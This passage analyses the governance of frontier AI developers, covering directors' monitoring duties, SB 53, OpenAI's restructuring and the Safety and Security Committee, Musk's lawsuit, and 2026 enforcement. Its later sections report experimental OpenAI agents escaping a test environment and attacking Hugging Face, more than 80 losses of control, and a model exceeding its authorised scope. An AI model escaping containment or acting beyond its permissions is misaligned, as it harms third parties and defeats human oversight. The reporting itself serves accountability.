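Anthropic already has parts of this. Its board receives every Risk Report and quarterly updates on employees' reports that the company has broken the policy. The board must also hear promptly of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, but OpenAI Group PBC's own directors have the duty to monitor that company. Those directors need the same warnings, whether through people who sit on both boards or by a separate route.

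The duty has two limits. First, it concerns information rather than outcomes, so a board that reads a clear warning, discusses it honestly and releases the model anyway will usually have met the duty. Second, courts apply it most readily when a company has broken the law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored the danger of mortgage losses, because courts leave judgments about business risk to directors. Lawyers for an AI developer would argue that releasing a powerful model is also a business risk.

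People harmed by a model cannot sue over the duty to monitor, because only a stockholder can do so, on the company's behalf. Delaware requires a 2% shareholding for suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, but that requirement probably does not apply to the duty to monitor, which is separate. A small stockholder in Anthropic or OpenAI may therefore be able to sue over monitoring even though they could not sue over the mission.

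### What state law adds

California has made it easier to argue that a developer broke the law by departing from its safety framework. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

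California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. For the smallest company with these duties, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for one with $50 billion in revenue it is 0.002%. The penalty alone would not deter a developer from a profitable release. The duty to comply may matter more for directors, because the business judgment rule does not protect a decision to knowingly break the law. If a board learned that its company was ignoring its published framework and did nothing, a stockholder would have a much better claim under *Caremark* than the stockholders who sued Citigroup's directors had.

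The law does not stop a developer from weakening its framework before releasing a model. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could relax a requirement, release a model the next day, and publish and explain the change several weeks later. Anthropic goes further in its own policy, which commits it to publishing changes no later than the day they take effect.

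Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their voluntary policies from the documents they use to comply with the law. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that OpenAI (2026) says go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. This is understandable, since few companies would publish ambitious goals if missing one could lead to a fine. As a result, the duty to comply probably does not cover the most demanding promises, including Anthropic's promises to delay and the Trust's right to approve certain Risk Reports.

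SB 53 can still apply indirectly to a developer's voluntary safety promises, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer could break that rule by secretly ignoring a voluntary policy it claimed to follow, but not by openly abandoning the policy.

Under OpenAI's legal framework, the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until additional safeguards have reduced that risk enough. California law now requires OpenAI to follow this rule, which is close to the founders' rule against releasing a dangerous model. But OpenAI itself decides what level of risk is acceptable and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a risk threshold, and no outside body has to consent.

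New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits to this approach. An auditor can compare a company's records with its framework, whereas an attorney general would otherwise have to rely on what the company had published or an employee had disclosed. But an audit will not find much if the framework is vague, and a company can pass an audit and still release a model that stricter rules would have stopped.

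### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it might face political pressure or bad publicity, but not a fine like those possible under SB 53.

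The accord goes further than California's law on board organisation. The law requires a developer to describe its internal governance but lets the company decide how to organise its board. How long the new committees last will depend on whether each company creates them by board resolution or in its certificate of incorporation.

The accord could also have legal effects its signatories did not intend. An auditor who finds that staff skipped a safety test may report this to the board's committee, and the report will remain in the company's records. If the directors do nothing and a disaster follows, a stockholder could use the report to show that they knew about the skipped test.

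## OpenAI's restructuring under two attorneys general, 2024 to 2025

At OpenAI, executives decide whether to release a model, but a committee of the non-profit's directors can stop a release. That power now rests partly on promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who spent a year deciding whether to oppose its plans for a new structure. The first of those plans would have ended the non-profit's control of the business.

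### The plans of December 2024 and May 2025

OpenAI (2024) published the first plan on December 27, 2024. Under it, the for-profit arm, then a limited liability company, would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The non-profit would own some shares, hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

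OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI argued that investors providing money on that scale wanted conventional equity. It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. OpenAI had designed the structure that way in 2019, when it required investors to agree that the mission came before profit.

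In April 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. It argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI, and that the non-profit pursued this purpose mainly by controlling how the business developed the technology. The coalition concluded that giving up control would violate both the certificate and the directors' duty to the public.

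OpenAI (2025) announced a revised plan on May 5. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but the non-profit would control it and own a large stake. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain explained why a promise of "control" resolved little. The non-profit had managed the business directly, but as a controlling stockholder it would mainly elect directors, who would owe only the ordinary PBC duty to balance competing interests. If those directors released a risky model because they thought the balance required it, the non-profit could replace them, but their successors would have the same facts and the same duty and might make the same choice.

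The attorneys general would also lose influence, because they supervise a charity's board but not the board of a company it owns. The letter asked for a certificate of incorporation that put the mission above all other interests, and for either stronger non-profit powers or another means of enforcement. OpenAI eventually accepted a narrower version of these terms.

### Why the attorneys general had leverage

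An ordinary company can change its form if its board and owners agree, but OpenAI's non-profit had irrevocably dedicated its assets to charitable purposes. Its most valuable assets were its control of the business and its right to all profits above the investors' caps. If its directors gave these up for less than they were worth, or for a purpose other than the mission, an attorney general could ask a court to intervene.

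Delaware had authority over the restructuring because OpenAI was incorporated there. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI intended to restructure, and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. California had authority because its charity law also covers out-of-state non-profits that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI did.

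Investors had good reason to wait for both attorneys general, because a court might undo a restructuring that either of them challenged. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a critical account from the day the deal closed, reported that the investment firm SoftBank had just approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. The attorneys general also treated safety as a matter of charity law. After reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they wrote to the board in September 2025 that OpenAI's mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce it.

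OpenAI also had leverage, because its executives had reportedly discussed leaving California if the restructuring failed. However, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if Bonta sued. OpenAI's first promise in its agreement with Bonta is to keep its headquarters in the state. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that promise among Bonta's main achievements.

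Legal experts told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance its mission, and Obsolete concluded that the officials' decision was political rather than legal. Politics probably explains part of the decision, but a lawsuit would also have been slow and uncertain. Even a victory might only have preserved the old structure, whereas the officials negotiated some safeguards that the old structure lacked, such as regular meetings with the state.

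### Who chooses the company's directors

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is dated October 27, 2025. The next day, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection on very similar terms, and OpenAI filed the certificate of incorporation of its new operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation.

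The Foundation controls the company through its Class N common stock, which gives it alone the power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and also lets it remove them at any time. The memorandum calls the power to appoint "sole" but not the power to remove, and other stockholders can also remove directors. They need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which cites the certificate. By default, they could remove directors only for cause. Obsolete's early report that only the Foundation could remove directors appears to be wrong.

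The other stockholders would find it hard to use their power to remove directors. When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If votes follow these stakes and the Foundation votes against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, the required support would fall to about 78% of the other shares. Even then, the other stockholders could remove only two directors a year on a board of eight, and the Foundation would appoint the replacements. They could therefore punish a director who blocked a profitable release, but could not take over the board.

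The certificate also protects Class N from amendment. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written consent to:

- change the article that states its mission, or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares, or create other shares that vote on directors, apart from some Class B stock
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder's rights

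The last of these covers changes made through a merger. The word "disproportionately" may leave a gap, since the company could argue that a change that hurts every class equally doesn't need consent.

OpenAI's stockholders have no override like the one Anthropic's stockholders hold over the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the protections last only while the Foundation holds the Class N shares, and its board could give those shares up. The directors would have to be able to defend that decision to the attorneys general as serving the mission.

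### The duty to consider only the mission

OpenAI Group's certificate requires the directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues," not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The drafters relied on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows such exceptions in a certificate. Not For Private Gain had objected in May that even directors chosen by the charity would have to weigh profit, and the clause removes that problem on these issues.

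Not For Private Gain counted twenty concessions that the officials had obtained, and in an update the following September it called this duty the most important (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The duty gives cautious directors a better defence than PBC status alone. If a stockholder sues over lost profit, they can answer that the certificate forbade them to consider profit.

The clause does less to restrain directors who want to go ahead. It covers everything the members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decide in that role, but for other decisions it leaves room to argue about what counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain regretted that the clause does not expressly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. A director could also honestly believe that the mission favours a quick release, because the revenue will pay for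 safety research or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. A court would struggle to tell that belief from a concern for profit.

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's consent to change the clause, as well as the usual approval of its board and stockholders. If the company's directors ignore the clause, the Foundation can sue as a stockholder or replace them. Other stockholders may also have a right to sue, but little reason to use it. The attorneys general can act if the Foundation fails to defend the mission.

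### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with Altman as one of its first members, so he helped oversee his own management's decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI made the SSC an independent committee led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, and Altman left it. The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published when the restructuring closed.

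The attorneys general required the SSC to remain a committee of the Foundation instead of moving to the company. The committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models across OpenAI. Under the memorandum, it can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models," even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds for release.

The certificate's published terms do not include this power. The SSC belongs to the Foundation and the models to OpenAI Group, so OpenAI promised that the two would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This sounds close to a rule against releasing a dangerous model without a safety body's approval, but the right has to be "consistent with current practice," which outsiders cannot check without the 2024 consent. The committee can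 clearly stop a release. It is less clear that executives must wait for its approval, because the published safety framework does not require it.

The Foundation's board can amend its own 2024 consent, and the two organisations can amend the contract together. California is entitled to copies of the contract and any material amendment. It is also entitled to advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how far in advance. OpenAI could have made the power harder to weaken by writing it into the certificate as a right of the Class N shares. Any change would then have required a stockholder vote and a public filing.

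If OpenAI Group ignored a halt, the Foundation could sue under the contract or replace the company's directors. The committee could do little if the rest of the Foundation's board refused to support it, but an attorney general could then take the Foundation to court. Not For Private Gain also questioned whether part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees without their own full-time staff and outside experts.

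### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring closed, eight of the Foundation's nine directors, all except Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Those eight could dismiss the company's directors only by dismissing themselves or each other. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance."

The attorneys general required some separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. The SSC's chair may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors get. Within a year, a second Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. California's terms call for a "current" director, so OpenAI could comply by having an existing director leave the company's board. Not For Private Gain wanted a new person with relevant expertise. Either way, people with duties to both organisations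 would still hold most of the Foundation's board seats.

These directors must attend annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the Foundation directors' legal duty to the mission reduces the problem somewhat, because the attorneys general can enforce it. Enforcement helps most in flagrant cases, and less if a director who has spent months planning a product sincerely underestimates its dangers.

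The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. *Obsolete* cited research by two watchdog groups into Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could benefit from its commercial success. If those three do not count as independent, and Altman does not because he is an employee, only four of the original eight directors were independent.

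The bylaws OpenAI Group adopted in October 2025 made it harder to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an article in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks about evidence from an expert witness for Elon Musk. With seven such directors, that means five votes. In 2023, a simple majority of the non-profit's board was enough to dismiss Altman. The Foundation could still get around the new requirement by first replacing directors who refused to vote for dismissal.

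### Meetings, notice and enforcement

The Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and OpenAI Group's senior managers must be available to do so every quarter. Attorneys general often learn of trouble at a charity only from a complaint or the news, so regular meetings give them a chance to ask about a model before it causes harm. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of public benefit corporations.

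The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that materially reduces the rights of Class N, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count until it includes all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review it. This gives the state time to prepare a lawsuit but no power to veto the change. The notice requirement does not cover model releases. It also does not expressly cover changes to the clause on considering only the mission, although deleting that clause would breach another part of the agreement.

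Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, but a future attorney general could give it. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and gives the public no right to sue. Its only parties are the attorney general and the non-profit Foundation, so if OpenAI Group misbehaved, the state's most direct claim under the memorandum would be that the Foundation had failed to use its powers.

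The table lists where each term appears, as far as the published documents show. The attorneys general can also enforce the certificate's terms indirectly, through the conditions they set and their supervision of the Foundation.

| Term | Where it sits | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and removes directors; others can remove some by a two-thirds vote | Certificate, as Class N and stockholder rights | OpenAI Group's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's consent if Class N would lose rights | The Foundation; other stockholders for their own removal right |
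| Protection of Class N from harmful amendments | Certificate | OpenAI Group's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's consent | The Foundation |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Certificate | OpenAI Group's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's consent | The Foundation, and possibly other stockholders |
| SSC can halt a release | The Foundation board's 2024 consent, a contract with OpenAI Group, and both states' conditions | The Foundation and OpenAI Group, after notice to California | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
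| Two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | Both states' conditions | OpenAI, with the officials' agreement | The attorneys general |
| Regular meetings and 21-day notice | Both states' conditions | OpenAI, with the officials' agreement | The attorneys general |
| Two-thirds vote to dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI Group's bylaws | Stockholders, and the board if the certificate allows | Stockholders |

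The OpenAI Charter has weaker legal standing than the terms in the certificate. OpenAI Group must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this requirement a key concession. The Charter renews OpenAI's earlier promise to assist a safer rival. But that promise is not in the certificate, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

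### What replaced the profit cap

OpenAI abolished the caps on investors' returns and gave everyone ordinary stock. In May 2025, Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. Obsolete found this unconvincing, because the caps would have cost investors little if competition made extraordinary profits unlikely.

In return for its rights under the old structure, the Foundation received its 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The warrant pays out if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, and pays more the further the price exceeds that level. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers.

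The restructuring left the charity better off if OpenAI does moderately well, but worse off if OpenAI earns more than any company in history, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. The non-profit's direct stake in the old company was reportedly about 2% in 2023. At the $500 billion valuation implied by the restructuring, that stake would be worth $10 billion, while the new 26% stake is worth $130 billion. But the non-profit had also owned everything above the caps. Obsolete described a scenario, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, the overwhelming majority of that would have gone to the non-profit. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before the warrant and any dilution.

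Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant would encourage the Foundation, and therefore the SSC, to favour speed over caution. OpenAI has since explained that the payout depends on the share price when the warrant expires. That weakens the incentive to rush a particular release, because an early rise in the price adds nothing to the payout unless it lasts. The Foundation still has a large financial interest in the company's growth, and the mission-only duty exists partly to keep such interests out of safety decisions.

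### Who decides that AGI has arrived

The non-profit also lost a contractual power over AGI. Under its earlier agreements with Microsoft, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025), and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The non-profit could therefore have kept its most powerful systems off the market without breaking its promises to its largest investor. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early to escape the deal.

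Microsoft could block the restructuring, and it obtained new terms in exchange for its support. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails." A declaration would still end revenue sharing and some of Microsoft's rights to research, but it would no longer cut off Microsoft's access to the models.

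On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment to its agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." The announcement does not mention AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the clause on AGI was gone, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) added that the expert panel and any duty to announce AGI were gone too. Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) described the partnership as revised again in July, but Microsoft had already given up exclusivity in April.

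The old clause could have mattered more than most statements of principle, because it determined what OpenAI owed Microsoft, a powerful investor. It was vulnerable because Microsoft was the only other party to the contract and wanted to remove it. The attorneys general did not make OpenAI keep the clause, and their 21-day notice does not cover changes to commercial contracts. The Foundation can still use the SSC to stop the release of an AGI system that it considers unsafe. But it no longer has a right to withhold AGI from Microsoft for other reasons, such as a fear of concentrating too much power in one company.

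### How the two sides judged the result

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) presented the restructuring as a gain for the mission. He wrote that the non-profit had kept control and become one of the best-funded philanthropic organisations ever, with an initial commitment to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society against the risks of AI. He credited the talks with the attorneys general for several improvements. OpenAI also claimed to have the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

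Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It counted the mission-only duty, the SSC's powers and the state's continuing oversight among the main gains. The losses it listed, compared with the 2019 structure, were the non-profit's direct management of the business, the priority of the mission outside safety and security, the profits above the caps and the right to govern AGI. In its view, OpenAI could still mostly put humanity first but had lost some of the safeguards that stopped it from doing otherwise.

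OpenAI and the objectors were partly using different baselines. OpenAI compared itself with other AI developers, and its claim has some support formally, because the Foundation appoints the whole board, while Anthropic's Trust appoints only some of the directors, and the SSC can halt any release. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they choose, which Anthropic's trustees do not. The objectors' comparison with 2019 is the better test of whether the charity's directors stayed faithful to its purpose, and by that test the Foundation gave up a good deal. Some of what it gave up had existed mainly in legal form, since in 2023 the old board had full legal control and still could not make its most important decision last.

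## Lawsuits and the first year of OpenAI's new structure, 2026

The attorneys general let OpenAI restructure without a court ruling on what its non-profit owed to the people who had funded it. Elon Musk had been seeking such a ruling from a federal court in California since August 2024.

### Musk's claim that his donations created a trust

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He argued that he did so on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a non-profit working for the public, and that this created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use the money only for that purpose. The court had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had established a trust and, if so, whether Sam Altman and Greg Brockman broke it when they restructured OpenAI (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

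OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation contains no promise that the organisation will never run a for-profit business. Musk was asking the court to find a stronger promise in the founders' messages than in the organisation's own documents. A trust with that term would have bound the directors even though the certificate lacked it. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them break the trust. He wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust, Altman removed from the leadership and the 2025 restructuring undone.

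OpenAI's lawyers answered that no binding agreement had required the company to remain purely a non-profit, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman told the jury he struggled to understand the accusation of trying to "steal a charity." He and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla.

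Donors usually cannot sue a charity, so Musk tried to bring in an official who could. His *First Amended Complaint* (2024) named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant because Bonta had not agreed to join as a plaintiff. Bonta's office formally declined to join the suit in April 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechRider's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*. The office did not see how the suit served the public interest, and thought Musk seemed to want the charity's assets for his own purposes. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that Musk would not want to buy OpenAI if its non-profit structure stayed as it was.

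### A verdict about dates

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The cut-off dates were therefore August 2021 and August 2022.

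OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, or that he did not know of it until then. He said this investment removed the profit caps, although OpenAI formally abolished them only in 2025.

The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. She had twice refused to dismiss the case on the same ground before trial, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult now that a jury had settled those facts. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) covers a different appeal, in a case in which xAI accuses OpenAI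 of stealing trade secrets.

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the decision was "a substantive one." Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said there was no finding on breach of charitable trust. Molo is right about what the case means for other founding promises, because the court did not decide whether a founder's assurances to a donor can create a trust, whether OpenAI had created one, or whether moving the business into a for-profit company would breach it.

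The verdict shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that an organisation abandons in stages. A donor may have little harm to show at the first stage, but may miss the deadline to sue by waiting for the last. Founders can reduce this problem by writing down what counts as a breach and who may sue over it.

An attorney general may also face different time limits for suing than a donor does. In a petition to Bonta, the San Francisco Foundation cited a 1964 California case on the attorney general's power to investigate a charity's transactions and enforce a charitable trust. Bonta could still argue that OpenAI broke its founding promise, but his agreement not to object to the restructuring would make that harder.

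### How OpenAI kept the conditions

Musk's trial produced some of the best evidence on how OpenAI's new structure works. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board, testified that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said it had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review, and nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee used its power.

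Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, gave a less reassuring description. He called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." Under the attorneys general's conditions, though, the Foundation is supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions as well as give away money.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed twenty conditions one by one. It rated OpenAI compliant on only five and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because outsiders could not check. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, for example. The review found possible breaches of three conditions:

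- the duty to consider only the mission on safety and security
- the duty to give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs
- the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent

The safety concern arose mainly from a July 2026 attack in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes.

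The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a harsher assessment by critics who had already written to Bonta in May, appeared around the anniversary of the agreement. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with California weakens some of the report's criticisms.

The memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, whatever staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. This term is in one way more useful than the one the report card describes, which would require the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. If the SSC has no staff of its own, the Foundation may never have asked for any. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company, which would have to pay for the staff.

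Critics also object that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement. The memorandum protects the mission as written in the Foundation's certificate, and Not For Private Gain found no change in that wording. The report card says OpenAI's Preparedness team ended just before the Hugging Face attack, but the OECD's summary of press reports says it ended in August, after the attack.

The evidence on conflicts of interest is stronger. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. According to ArcaMax, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, argued in a letter to Bonta that the contract was evidence of self-dealing and required the special approval procedures in California's charity law. The memorandum does not forbid such holdings but requires "robust"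 conflict-of-interest policies, so whether OpenAI breached it would depend on how the company approved the contract. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the report card.

### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board

On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the attorneys general's deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the SSC. Christiano is an AI safety researcher and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He became the second Foundation director, after Kolter, without a seat on the company's board.

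Even the report card says that Christiano's appointment met the condition. He would not qualify if "current" in California's terms meant someone who was already on the board in October 2025, but that reading would make little sense, since a newcomer is more independent of the company than a director who has just left its board.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He described his decision to join as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

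The appointment gives the SSC technical expertise, which outside critics had wanted, but does much less to address the overlap between the boards. In July the Foundation had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. The nine directors who serve on both boards can outvote Christiano and Kolter on the Foundation's board, which controls the SSC's authority. Christiano's influence therefore depends largely on whether the other committee members agree with him.

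### Who decided to pause

OpenAI held back its work several times in 2026. In August it paused some training and testing of Astra, its next flagship model, which was close to a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then paused work, including training, in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

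The public accounts attribute these decisions to OpenAI, not to the SSC. If the SSC had ordered any of them, that would be strong evidence that the new structure can stop a profitable model. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but that is a different task. Kolter testified in May, before these decisions, so the two delays in his testimony must be different ones.

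The SSC may have pressed for the pauses in private, or executives may have acted because they expected it to step in. But the published evidence shows only that OpenAI's executives were willing to stop after a serious and embarrassing incident, not that the committee could have stopped executives who wanted to continue. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing a record of the SSC's decisions, as Not For Private Gain has requested.

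OpenAI had said it would update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical level of capability, so that the safeguards would be ready. It classified Astra as critical in cyber capability without having made that update. The public also does not know whether the SSC agreed to this.

### California sues OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, 2026, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

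In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had allegedly ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. Its own account supports part of this. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required." After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

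The complaint also covers later discoveries, including OpenAI's disclosure to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

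Bonta relies on two broad laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and he argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

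Neither claim depends on the memorandum, and Bonta does not mention it in the complaint's opening paragraphs. SB 53 was probably a poor fit too, because the framework it requires OpenAI to follow mostly covers models deployed outside the company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models.

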